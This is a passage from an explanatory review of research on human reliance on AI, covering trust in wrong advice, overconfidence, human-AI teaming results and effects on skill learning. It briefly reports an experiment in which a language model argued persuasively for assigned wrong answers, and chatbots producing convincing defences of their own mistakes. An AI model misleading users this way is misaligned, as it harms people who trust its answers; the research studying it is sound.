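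But people could check those answers, which makes blind acceptance harder to excuse. Anyone can add the price of the apple to the price of the sandwich. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm an error would do. Suppose a check takes 20 seconds and always reveals a mistake. If the AI is wrong half the time, a person finds one error for every 40 seconds of checking, on average. If it is wrong one time in 20, each error takes nearly seven minutes to find. Few people would spend that long on a quiz answer, but it is worth the time to avoid a wrong diagnosis. The doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and access to other sources, so they had much more reason to check than people answering film trivia.

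Telling people that the AI may be wrong is not always enough to stop them from accepting its wrong answers either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) warned participants that their adviser might not always be correct and asked them to think critically. The adviser was a language model (GPT-4.5 in the first experiment) instructed to argue as persuasively as possible for an answer the researchers had assigned. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mainly on physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with the adviser and could change their answers.

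When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, an adviser that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48% respectively. A general warning apparently gave people no way to tell a good adviser from a bad one. In the first experiment, participants had averaged only 49% on the 30 questions, about the same as guessing, so they had little knowledge of their own to check the adviser against.

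Some of the deference that remained after feedback is much harder to defend. The first experiment ended with a question that each participant had felt unsure about. When the adviser had been wrong four times in a row, 61% of people still abandoned their first answer after hearing its advice, compared with about 40% who might have switched by chance. With only two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because one can pick the opposite of its advice. Participants in this group afterwards rated their adviser as often incorrect (5.6 on a seven-point scale), so many had apparently noticed its record and followed it anyway. They may not have thought of it as an AI, since the instructions called it only "an advisor".

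### Confidence in borrowed answers

High confidence in a wrong answer can also be reasonable. Someone who believes that a chatbot is right three times out of four should be about 75% sure of what it tells them, which is close to the average confidence in the film experiment. But this confidence reflects a general opinion of chatbots, so it is of little help in judging whether a particular answer is right.

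Without the AI, participants in Study 2 by Marcoccia and colleagues gave an average confidence of 29.6 and were right 28% of the time. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the confidence ratings include questions that people answered with "I don't know", but on the whole participants seem to have been aware of how little they knew. With the AI, they gave an average confidence of 75.9 and were right 10% of the time. They were worse at judging their own accuracy with the AI, even if every one of them had good reason to trust it.

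Shaw and Nave found a smaller increase in overconfidence. In Study 1, average confidence was 65.3% without the chatbot and 77.0% with it. Accuracy was also about 5 points higher with the chatbot, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew only from about 20 points to about 26. Most of the overconfidence was therefore present without AI. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

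In Study 3, where people rated their confidence in each answer separately, they were as confident after wrong advice as after right advice. A rating 10 points higher still went with 22% better odds of being correct. But people use their confidence to decide whether to look again, ask a colleague or admit they don't know, and here it didn't help them notice the chatbot's errors. A manager who checks only the answers staff feel unsure about would miss many of the mistakes that came from the AI.

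## Under-reliance and the quality of finished work

In the experiments with planted errors, researchers set a high error rate for the AI. Chatbots are right more often in ordinary use, so people can also get worse results by ignoring them. Any comparison of ways of working with AI has to include those losses.

### Aversion and appreciation

Psychologists were studying how people reject good machine advice before chatbots were common. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people make forecasts, such as how well applicants would do at business school. Participants chose whether to be paid based on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

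*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports a seemingly opposite result, that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two results are compatible because these participants had generally not seen the algorithm fail. The preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and experienced forecasters discounted the algorithm's advice, which made them less accurate. Under-reliance is therefore most likely among people who have seen the AI make mistakes or are confident in their own judgement.

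### Students who passed up good help

*Do Students Rely on AI?* describes a field study at an American university in autumn 2023. Students on introductory courses in subjects such as chemistry and economics had regular sessions with a peer tutor. During three weeks, the researchers replaced the tutor with ChatGPT-4 for the first 30 minutes of the sessions, while students took a short quiz. Of the 216 students assigned to the chatbot, 34 never used it. The other 182 produced 315 conversations, each about one quiz question.

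With no first answers to compare with the final ones, the researchers recorded four things about each conversation: whether ChatGPT's replies were factually correct, whether they addressed what the student had asked, whether the student followed them, and whether the student's final answer was right. A wrong reply counted automatically as irrelevant. The counts can be arranged like this:

| ChatGPT's reply | Conversations | Student followed it | Right after following | Right after not following |
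|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 212 | 131 (62%) | 65 of 131 (50%) | 35 of 81 (43%) |
| Correct but irrelevant | 47 | 2 (4%) | 1 of 2 | 6 of 45 (13%) |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) | 17 of 30 (57%) | 9 of 26 (35%) |

The researchers concluded that students relied little on the AI and did not over-rely on it. In 46 conversations students ignored good help and got the question wrong, and in only 13 they followed a wrong reply and got it wrong. But ChatGPT was usually right, so students had far more chances to make the first mistake. They made the first in 22% of the conversations with good help (46 of 212) and the second in 23% of those with wrong replies (13 of 56), so they were about equally prone to both. They also followed wrong replies at nearly as high a rate as good ones.

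The 47 irrelevant replies show a different kind of under-reliance. One student asked whether "this" could be solved with L'Hôpital's rule, a method from calculus, without telling ChatGPT what the problem was. Only seven of the 47 conversations ended in a right answer. Pasting in the quiz question would have given ChatGPT the missing context, even though it sounds like a lazier approach.

Following good advice seems to have helped little, because a reply counted as "correct" if it answered the student's own question, even if it didn't answer the quiz question. One student asked for the formula relating heat to entropy and got it, but then divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently because the student had left the temperature in Celsius. A wrong answer after good advice was the most common outcome, with 66 cases.

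The students chose whether to follow the advice, and there was no group without AI, so the table can't show how much ChatGPT helped. A language model did most of the labelling. It agreed with human labels more than 85% of the time, which leaves enough errors to distort the smaller cells. The students were also new to ChatGPT and used to a human tutor, so their reluctance may no longer be typical now that nearly all students use AI.

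### Doctors and the AI they consulted

Randomised trials give a better measure of what people gain from AI. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) had 50 doctors work through written cases, half with only their usual resources and half with GPT-4 as well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports median scores of 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it. The adjusted difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases.

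On these cases, a doctor who copied out GPT-4's answers would have scored higher than the typical doctor who considered them, as long as the answers were as good as those the researchers obtained. The size of that advantage is uncertain, because the formal test compared GPT-4 with the doctors who didn't have it, and its confidence interval ran from 2 to 30 points.

It is also unclear why the doctors gained so little. Goh and colleagues suggested that some doctors wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. Dismissing a correct suggestion is under-reliance, but a doctor who wrote a poor prompt may never have seen a correct suggestion. The trial didn't test any of these explanations.

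*From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, took prompting as its starting point and used a version of GPT-4 set up to collaborate on diagnoses. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to get the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, or to use traditional tools. It is one of the few studies that randomised how people worked with an AI, not only whether they had one.

| Trial | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
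|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 90% |

Clinicians in both AI groups did better than those with traditional tools, and the AI's lead over them was no longer statistically significant. The two trials used different cases and scoring, so it is unclear whether the new set-up narrowed the gap.

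People who know less about the task can gain much more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 trial with 68 students, those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, versus 32.4% for those without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with the model and none of the others got the diagnosis right. An AI that makes many mistakes offers less. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), GPT-4 was only moderately accurate on difficult medical images, and its standard output gave doctors no significant benefit.

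Diagnosis has a right answer, but doctors must also decide what to do next, where several options may be reasonable. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested these decisions with 92 doctors, again randomly assigned, and those with GPT-4 scored roughly six points higher than those without. So the small gain in the first trial isn't a general rule about doctors. All these results come from written cases, where somebody has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to include. An AI can't do that work from a text box, so a high score for the AI working alone overstates how well it would replace a doctor.

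### Averages over hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare scores on different scales, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g* = (average of the combination − average of the comparison) / standard deviation

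If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is an advantage of 5 points.

The human-AI combinations did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. But they did worse than the better of the person and the AI, with a *g* of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on average there was no complementary performance. The comparison with people alone is the relevant one if the law or common sense requires a person to make the decision, while the comparison with the better of the two matters if the AI could do the job alone.

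The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same set-up for several tasks, in two of which the AI was equally accurate:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
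|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one, for example, has little basis for overruling the AI.

The results also differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. When the task was to choose among fixed options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When it was to create something, such as a text or an image, they did slightly better (*g* = 0.19), though only 34 results concerned creation and the gain could be due to chance. One possible reason for the difference is that creative work includes routine parts that people can leave to an AI while they supply the idea.

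Nobody randomly assigned these features to experiments, so other differences between the studies may explain some of the pattern. The comparison is also slightly biased against combinations, because the standard is whichever of the person and the AI scored higher. When their scores are close, the higher one is often partly due to luck.

A more obvious worry is that the experiments are old. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that they mostly tested systems that sort cases into categories, not today's language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the analysis for generative AI alone, using AI agents to find papers and extract the results. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than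 the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35).

The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Excluding the eight experiments that fitted the overall pattern worst shrinks it to −0.20. The human checks on the agents' work were small. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed studies, so few of them can have tested the strongest models of late 2026. But replacing older AI with generative AI has evidently not removed the shortfall.

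Dividing the work between the person and the AI may help. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task. In the 2026 analysis, combinations with some division of labour did better relative to both standards. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the finding as a hypothesis for future experiments.

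The averages also hide some clear successes. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order after a language model had adjusted a conventional algorithm's recommendations. They scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, the algorithm with only the model or the algorithm with only people. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which pooled human and AI answers were more accurate than those from humans or AIs alone, because people and AIs tended to make different mistakes.

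Adding human judgements to an AI's can also make forecasts worse, as the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* found. The best human forecasters picked the more successful fundraiser in three out of five pairs of ventures, and the best AI did so in nearly four out of five. People's errors differed from the AI's here too, but their judgements apparently added more noise than information.

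### Centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators

All these averages combine people who used the AI in very different ways. Randazzo and colleagues studied these differences among 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, who had to write a memo to the chief executive of a fictional company recommending which of its three brands deserved investment. The consultants had interview notes, business data and a tool built on GPT-4. The researchers scored each memo on whether it chose the right brand and how persuasive it was.

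In *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, four members of the team (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describe three styles they found in nearly 5,000 exchanges with the AI.

- *Cyborgs* (60%) worked with the AI at every stage. They split the task into pieces, challenged its answers and asked it to check them.
- *Centaurs* (14%) kept control of the analysis and used the AI for particular jobs. One asked how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in a spreadsheet.
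- *Self-automators* (27%) gave the AI the data and the whole task in one or two prompts. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, 44% of them accepted the result without changing anything.

Self-automation is close to thoughtless use as Hou and colleagues define it, and cyborgs did much of what counts as reflective use. Centaurs don't match any of the four patterns well, because their distinguishing feature is how little they handed over to the AI.

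Centaurs chose the right brand most often. Centaurs and cyborgs wrote about equally persuasive memos, and self-automators wrote less persuasive ones. Cyborgs were less accurate partly because the AI's arguments led some of them to accept wrong answers. Even when they asked it to check its work, it sometimes produced convincing arguments for its mistake, as the chatbot did when people questioned its survival rankings.

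The consultants chose their own styles, so the ranking doesn't show that a self-automator would have done better by working like a centaur. Perhaps the best analysts saw no need to hand over the analysis. The centaurs were also a small group, about 34 people. Walsh reports in *3 ways to use AI* that the researchers think self-automation may be more common than 27% in ordinary offices, because these consultants were highly motivated and knew researchers were watching.

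### When the delegators came first

Another study that sorted people by how they worked found nearly the opposite. *How Do Students Collaborate with AI in Problem-Solving Tasks?*, presented at the American Educational Research Association's meeting in April 2026, grouped college students by how they solved a complex problem with an AI. It labelled the groups Delegated Reasoning, Concerted Interpretation and Delegated Elaboration. The Delegated Reasoning group did best on the task, and significantly better than the Concerted Interpretation group. The Concerted Interpretation group reported more *cognitive self-regulation* (managing one's own thinking while working).

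The students who reported managing their own thinking more did worse, although teachers generally want students to do this. One explanation is that the AI reasoned better than the students, so those who let it reason got better answers. Another is that students who found the problem hard had to manage their thinking more and also did worse. The data fit both explanations because, as with the consultants, nobody assigned the students to a style of use.

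The students in the Delegated Reasoning group also used language closest in meaning to the AI's. This could be because they adopted its ideas, or because they gave it precise instructions and it followed them. The group may therefore include both students who copied the AI and students who directed it skilfully.

### Finished, valid and understood

A single score can't show whether delegation produced good work or just a lot of it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) graded completeness, validity and the person's understanding separately. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to do a data-science task that the company had given job applicants several days to complete. Everyone used the same AI agent, which could write and run code.

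The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, but the data didn't record who had left, as the brief mentioned. People had to invent a stand-in for leaving, and at this step the agent tended to make an error that data scientists call *label leakage*. Suppose the agent assumes that anyone whose meeting hours have halved has probably left, and then uses meeting hours to predict who leaves. The model will be over 90% accurate, but only because it reproduces the agent's own rule.

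Of the 15 people who got as far as building a model, 11 had label leakage in it, and none of the 11 noticed. The ways of working differed much more in how much people finished than in how valid it was:

| Way of working | People | Completeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning: pasted in the brief | 9 | 82% | 51% |
| Planning: explored the data and split up the task | 5 | 18% | 65% |
| Reviewing: skimmed the result | 9 | 79% | 52% |
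| Reviewing: gave critical guidance | 4 | 16% | 62% |

Ma and colleagues also rated how much of the decision-making each person had kept. People who kept more of it finished less of the task (rank correlation −.59, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship) but understood their work better (.73). One designer sent the agent only two prompts, handed in a complete notebook and could answer none of the questions about how the model worked. A data scientist who answered all of them had finished an eighth of the task.

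According to the paper's abstract, people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Only 17 notebooks were complete enough to grade for validity. People with high understanding scored 62% for validity and the rest scored 51%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All four people who gave critical guidance were also experts in data science, so their slightly higher validity scores may have come from their expertise rather than from how they reviewed.

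The eight experts understood their work better on average than the 12 novices (51% against 22%), but three of the experts scored zero. One of those three had delegated the work to several agents at once and still ran out of time before looking at the result.

People's feelings about the result were a poor guide to its quality. Those who were more willing to trust and delegate to AI before the session were much more confident in their output afterwards, but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. Seven of the 12 novices also kept less control than they had said they would, and none kept more.

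Ma and colleagues offer these results as hypotheses because their study included just 20 people from one company. The short time limit also favoured delegation. Those who started by exploring the data might have finished too if they had been given several days, as applicants used to be.

### When handing over the work pays

Two things can make heavy delegation the best way to get a good result. First, the AI may be better at the task, so that most of a person's changes make the work worse. Average results suggest this is true for people who work with an AI stronger than they are.

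The second is time. Suppose that the canteen plan must contain ten measures and that Ana has time to work out only three, each with a 90% chance of being sound. On average, she will have 2.7 sound measures. Daniel's chatbot writes all ten, so someone who marks the plan by counting sound measures should prefer Daniel's if more than 27% of them are sound.

The calculation changes if the canteen will act on the plan, because then each unsound measure does harm instead of just scoring nothing. It also changes if the measures depend on one another, since the whole plan fails if all ten rely on the same wrong costing. Label leakage is an error of this kind, because a model that predicts its own rule is useless however well the rest of the notebook explains it.

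In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues report a field experiment that randomly gave some consultants access to GPT-4 and compared their performance on tasks within and beyond the model's ability. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with access worked faster and produced better work. On a task chosen to be beyond the model's ability, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than consultants without access. The experiment shows that the same tool can improve or worsen the work of similar people depending on the task, but it randomised access, not how much people delegated.

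Newer models can do many tasks that GPT-4 could not. But a better AI can also make people careless about the errors that remain. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

Heavy delegation is therefore safest when someone can easily tell whether the result is right. How finished it looks is not much help, as Ma and colleagues found when they had participants review a flawed analysis without AI. Most participants caught errors visible in the text, such as a decision to leave out everyone who hadn't adopted the software under study, but almost none caught errors that required comparing a claim with the numbers behind it. For example, none of the 20 noticed that the analysis interpreted a correlation of −.005 as a real negative relationship.

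## What people can do afterwards without the AI

Handing most of a task to an AI can be the best way to finish it on time, but the person may face a similar task later without the AI. To measure any harm the help does to their later performance, researchers have some people practise with an AI and others without one, then give everyone the same problems to solve without AI.

### Practising with AI, then losing it

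Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students worked through practice problems and took a closed-book exam. Each exam problem closely matched one they had practised, and their practice and exam scores both counted towards their grades.

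The researchers randomly assigned classes to three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model (GPT-4) with hidden instructions to give hints but never a full solution. Teachers had also given it the correct answers and a list of common mistakes.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
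|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Practising with GPT Base lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 5 points from an average of 32. Students who had practised with GPT Tutor did about as well on the exam as those who had used only books, even though their practice scores had been more than twice as high. The estimate for GPT Tutor is precise enough to make a loss as large as GPT Base's unlikely.

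The students' impressions did not match their results. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper.

A much shorter session, of about 15 minutes, can produce a similar loss. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. The first used the fraction problems described at the start of this reference. In all three, the last three problems came after the AI was removed.

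| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: had AI | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overestimated the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more of the weaker problem solvers stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took beforehand without help. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

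The evidence that people become less persistent is therefore weaker than the evidence that they solve fewer problems. The researchers measured persistence by how often people skipped problems, and skipping explains only part of the drop in problems solved. In the first experiment, the share of problems skipped was 9 percentage points higher among people who had used the AI than among the others, and the share answered wrongly was 8 points higher. Nobody's pay depended on their answers, so people with more at stake might not give up so easily.

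The researchers suggest that people find their own pace painfully slow after seeing an AI solve problems in seconds, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. The experiments tested neither idea. They also removed the AI without warning, so some of the loss may come from the interruption.

Skilled adults can also learn less when AI helps them with something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The programmers with the assistant scored about 50%, compared with about 65% for the others (*p* = .010). The paper gives the gap as 17%, and later papers repeat that figure, but the gap was 4.15 points on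 a 27-point quiz, which is about 15%.

The assistant didn't save a statistically significant amount of time (*p* = .391), partly because some people spent many minutes composing questions. But all 26 programmers with the assistant completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. In an earlier pilot with 20 programmers, the assistant did save time, because people without it got stuck on Python syntax unrelated to Trio. The gap in quiz scores was even larger in the pilot.

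### Correct answers can cost learning too

People in most of these experiments had good reason to accept what the AI gave them. In the fraction experiments, the researchers gave the assistant the correct solution to every problem, so accepting its answers was a sensible way to get the practice problems right. Someone who typed "answer?" and copied the reply would score perfectly on any measure that judges reliance by whether the advice was right. This was over-reliance only in the sense that people handed over work they needed to do themselves.

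On the programming quiz, the gap between the two groups was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, so they had practised what these questions tested. This breakdown was exploratory, but it fits a well-established finding that learning often lasts longer when practice feels harder, for example because people have to recall something or correct their own mistakes. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) uses this finding to explain such results.

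Unlike the other assistants, GPT Base was often wrong. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?", the students' most common message, it was right only 51% of the time. Students did worse on practice problems where GPT Base tended to use a faulty method, but no worse than usual on the matching exam problems. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were mostly copying the answers without taking in the method, right or wrong. If so, a more accurate chatbot would have raised their practice scores further but done little for their exam results.

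People may also stop managing their own work. *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024) uses "metacognitive laziness" to describe learners depending on AI and leaving it to plan, monitor and evaluate what they are doing. In its experiment, 117 students wrote essays with different kinds of support, and those with ChatGPT spent less effort on working out what the task required and evaluating their progress. "Laziness" is a harsh word for this, because they improved their essays more than the others did, and Fan found no detectable difference in what the students learned about the topic or could apply elsewhere.

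### Asking for answers or for understanding

All these averages include people who used the AI in different ways. After the second fraction experiment, 61% of those who had the AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, 27% said they had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used it. Those who mainly got answers solved 65% of the final problems, those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and those who did not use the AI solved 89%. People who had never been offered the AI solved 77%.

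The groups may have differed from the start, so these results don't establish that hints are harmless and answers harmful. The non-users practised without help, just like the people who were never offered the AI, yet scored 12 points higher. Not using the AI is unlikely to have taught them more about fractions, so they were probably better or keener to begin with. The answer-seekers may likewise have been weaker or less keen. The groups didn't differ significantly on the test beforehand, but it had only three easy problems, so it could have missed real differences.

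Shen and Tamkin faced the same difficulty and had far fewer participants. They watched screen recordings of the programmers who had the assistant and described six patterns of use.

| Pattern | People | What they did | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | 2 | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 24 min | 86% |
| Hybrid code and explanation | 3 | Asked for code and an explanation together | 24 min | 68% |
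| Conceptual inquiry | 7 | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 22 min | 65% |
| Delegation | 4 | Had the AI write everything | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | 4 | Asked one or two questions, then handed over the coding | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative debugging | 4 | Had the AI check and fix their code again and again | 31 min | 24% |

The people in the first three rows averaged 69%, slightly above the programmers without AI, and those in the last three averaged 33%. These averages only describe what 24 people did. They don't show that the way of working caused the difference, because people chose their own. The highest score in the table comes from two programmers who may simply have been good at learning libraries.

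Still, the table contains two hints about what to test next. The two programmers with the highest scores first had the AI write the code, as the delegators did, and differed only in asking about it afterwards. Jin and colleagues similarly found that what students did with a reply seemed to matter more for learning than how they asked for it. The iterative debuggers sent many messages and took longest but learned least, so time and effort spent on a chatbot evidently don't guarantee learning if the person uses them to get the problem fixed.

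Conversations about board games give better evidence, because more people took part and Li and colleagues checked the findings of their first study in a second. They labelled each message by its *dialogue act*, meaning what the person was doing by sending it. For example, writing that you are considering the fifth column because it sets up a diagonal is *thinking aloud*, while asking for the best move is a *solution request*. They then calculated the share of each person's messages that contained each act.

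In the first study, 139 people finished a game of Connect Four with the assistant and then played a similar position alone. Those who played well alone had thought aloud more than the others. The second study, with 111 people playing Othello, tested whether thinking aloud and asking for solutions predicted how many discs people held at the end of a game, which decides who wins.

| Share of messages | Correlation with discs while the AI was available | Correlation with discs afterwards, without it |
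|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | −.05 | +.36 |
| Solution requests | +.38 | −.22 |

People who asked the AI for moves tended to play better during the assisted game but worse later, so anyone who judged these habits by the assisted game would recommend the wrong one for learning. The correlations with later play are moderate at best, and a correlation of .36 leaves nearly 90% of the variation in people's results unexplained.

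Thinking aloud was not clearly related to people's first move before the assistant appeared, their confidence in that move or how they rated their own skill. So, as far as the researchers could measure, it was not just a sign of already being good at the game. These measures are crude, though, and people who like puzzles may both think aloud more and learn faster.

Messages that asked for a solution also had about 13 times the odds of getting the best move in reply. To check whether the wording caused this, the researchers rewrote real messages and sent them to four AI models. Messages rewritten as direct requests got more direct answers, and those rewritten as questions about the previous move got more description of the board. This experiment shows that wording affects the replies, but it did not test what people learned from them.

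Unlike the students in Turkey, the Othello players did no worse on average after using AI. In the later games, those who had used the assistant held 0.25 more discs than 100 people who had played every game without AI (95% confidence interval −0.58 to 1.09). People who had thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages held 1.78 more. Simply asking for moves therefore did no detectable harm here, but people who did it gained no lasting benefit.

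### Working alone before asking

A person may ask for help at once or only after a long attempt. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) studied this timing with 124 people who solved logic puzzles, each of which involved putting six objects in order using five clues. People worked for about eight minutes without help, then for 20 minutes during which most could ask for help, then for about eight more minutes without it.

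Each request revealed the correct position of one object and cost part of a point, and points were worth money. The researchers randomly assigned people to a low price (0.1 points), a high price (0.18 points) or no access to help. The price was meant to change how often people asked for help, so that the researchers could see how asking affected people's skill.

The evidence that a higher price reduced requests for help is weak. People made 6.67 requests on average at the low price and 3.33 at the high price, but this difference reached only *p* < .10 in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in one direction. A standard two-sided test would give a *p* of about .14. The evidence is weaker still that people with low-priced help improved less than people with no help. Between the first and last phases, those with low-priced help improved by 1.32 correctly placed objects per minute, compared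 with 1.95 for those with none.

The groups differed more clearly in speed. In the last phase, people who had received cheap help averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for those who had received no help and 87 for those who had paid the high price. All three groups were equally accurate, so if cheap help did harm, it only made people slower.

Wu and colleagues also calculated each person's *solo share*, averaged over the puzzles in the middle phase:

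solo share = time spent working alone before asking for help / total time on the puzzle

Someone who asks after 60 seconds and finishes after 90 has a solo share of .67 on that puzzle, and someone who never asks has a solo share of 1. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much each person's underlying ability had changed, based on their speed and accuracy before and after. People with a higher solo share improved more, with a coefficient of .125 (95% credible interval .002 to .246). The number of requests had no association with improvement (.0004).

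This evidence suggests that people could ask for plenty of help and learn just as much if they first tried the puzzle properly. But the interval only just excludes zero, and 75 of the 124 people made no requests, including the 42 who couldn't, so the measure distinguishes among the other 49, all of whom chose when to ask. The result does fit the survey by Manikonda and colleagues, in which students who turned to AI before thinking about a problem reported more harm.

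When the researchers used people's performance in the middle phase of the puzzles to predict their final performance, the predictions were too high for those who had used the AI and too low for those who hadn't. A teacher who expects students to do as well in an exam as they did on homework with a chatbot will overestimate them in the same way.

### Using a skill and forming one

Whether a lost chance to practise matters depends on whether the person already has the skill. Fan distinguishes people who use AI to apply an ability they already have from people whose ability is still in *formation*. Abilities already formed belong to society's *stock* of skill. The same person can be in both groups, depending on the field. A programmer with ten years' experience draws on stock when she writes ordinary Python but is in formation when she learns the Trio library.

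If an experienced canteen manager and a first-year student pasted the same request for a food-waste plan into a chatbot and submitted the same reply, their chat logs would be identical. But the manager would have saved an hour on something she could have done herself, while the student would have missed an hour of learning how to do it.

AI companies hold records of millions of conversations, mostly about skilled work. These records show what people did with the AI but not whether they could later do it alone. Experiments measure that, but with about a thousand people at most. So nobody can say whether ordinary use of AI is reducing the skills that a whole population develops, a problem Fan calls the *stock–formation gap*. Fan adds that the evidence doesn't show such a reduction.

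Fan also distinguishes the interface people are given from how they divide the thinking with the AI, which explains why studies of how people used AI are hard to interpret. Researchers can randomly assign a chatbot that gives answers or one that gives hints, but they can't assign who does the thinking. One student may click through hints without reading them, while another may use an answer-giving chatbot to check work she has already done. Three of the experiments Fan reviewed randomised the interface or the type of feedback, and none randomised the division of mental work. Nearly all the results fit the idea that people learn if they do the thinking themselves, but the evidence for it so far comes from comparing people who chose to do so with people who didn't.

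Some people will never need to learn the skill. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which management consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4. Without it, they knew no more about data science than consultants who had used ordinary online resources. Using GPT-4 this way makes sense for a consultant who needs one analysis this year, but not for one who will have to check such analyses for a living.

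### When people learned more with AI

The strongest evidence against a general harm comes from Contractor and Reyes's *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). They gave 211 students at an American college up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use ordinary ChatGPT, with no safeguards for learning, and supervisors watched to make sure the others didn't.

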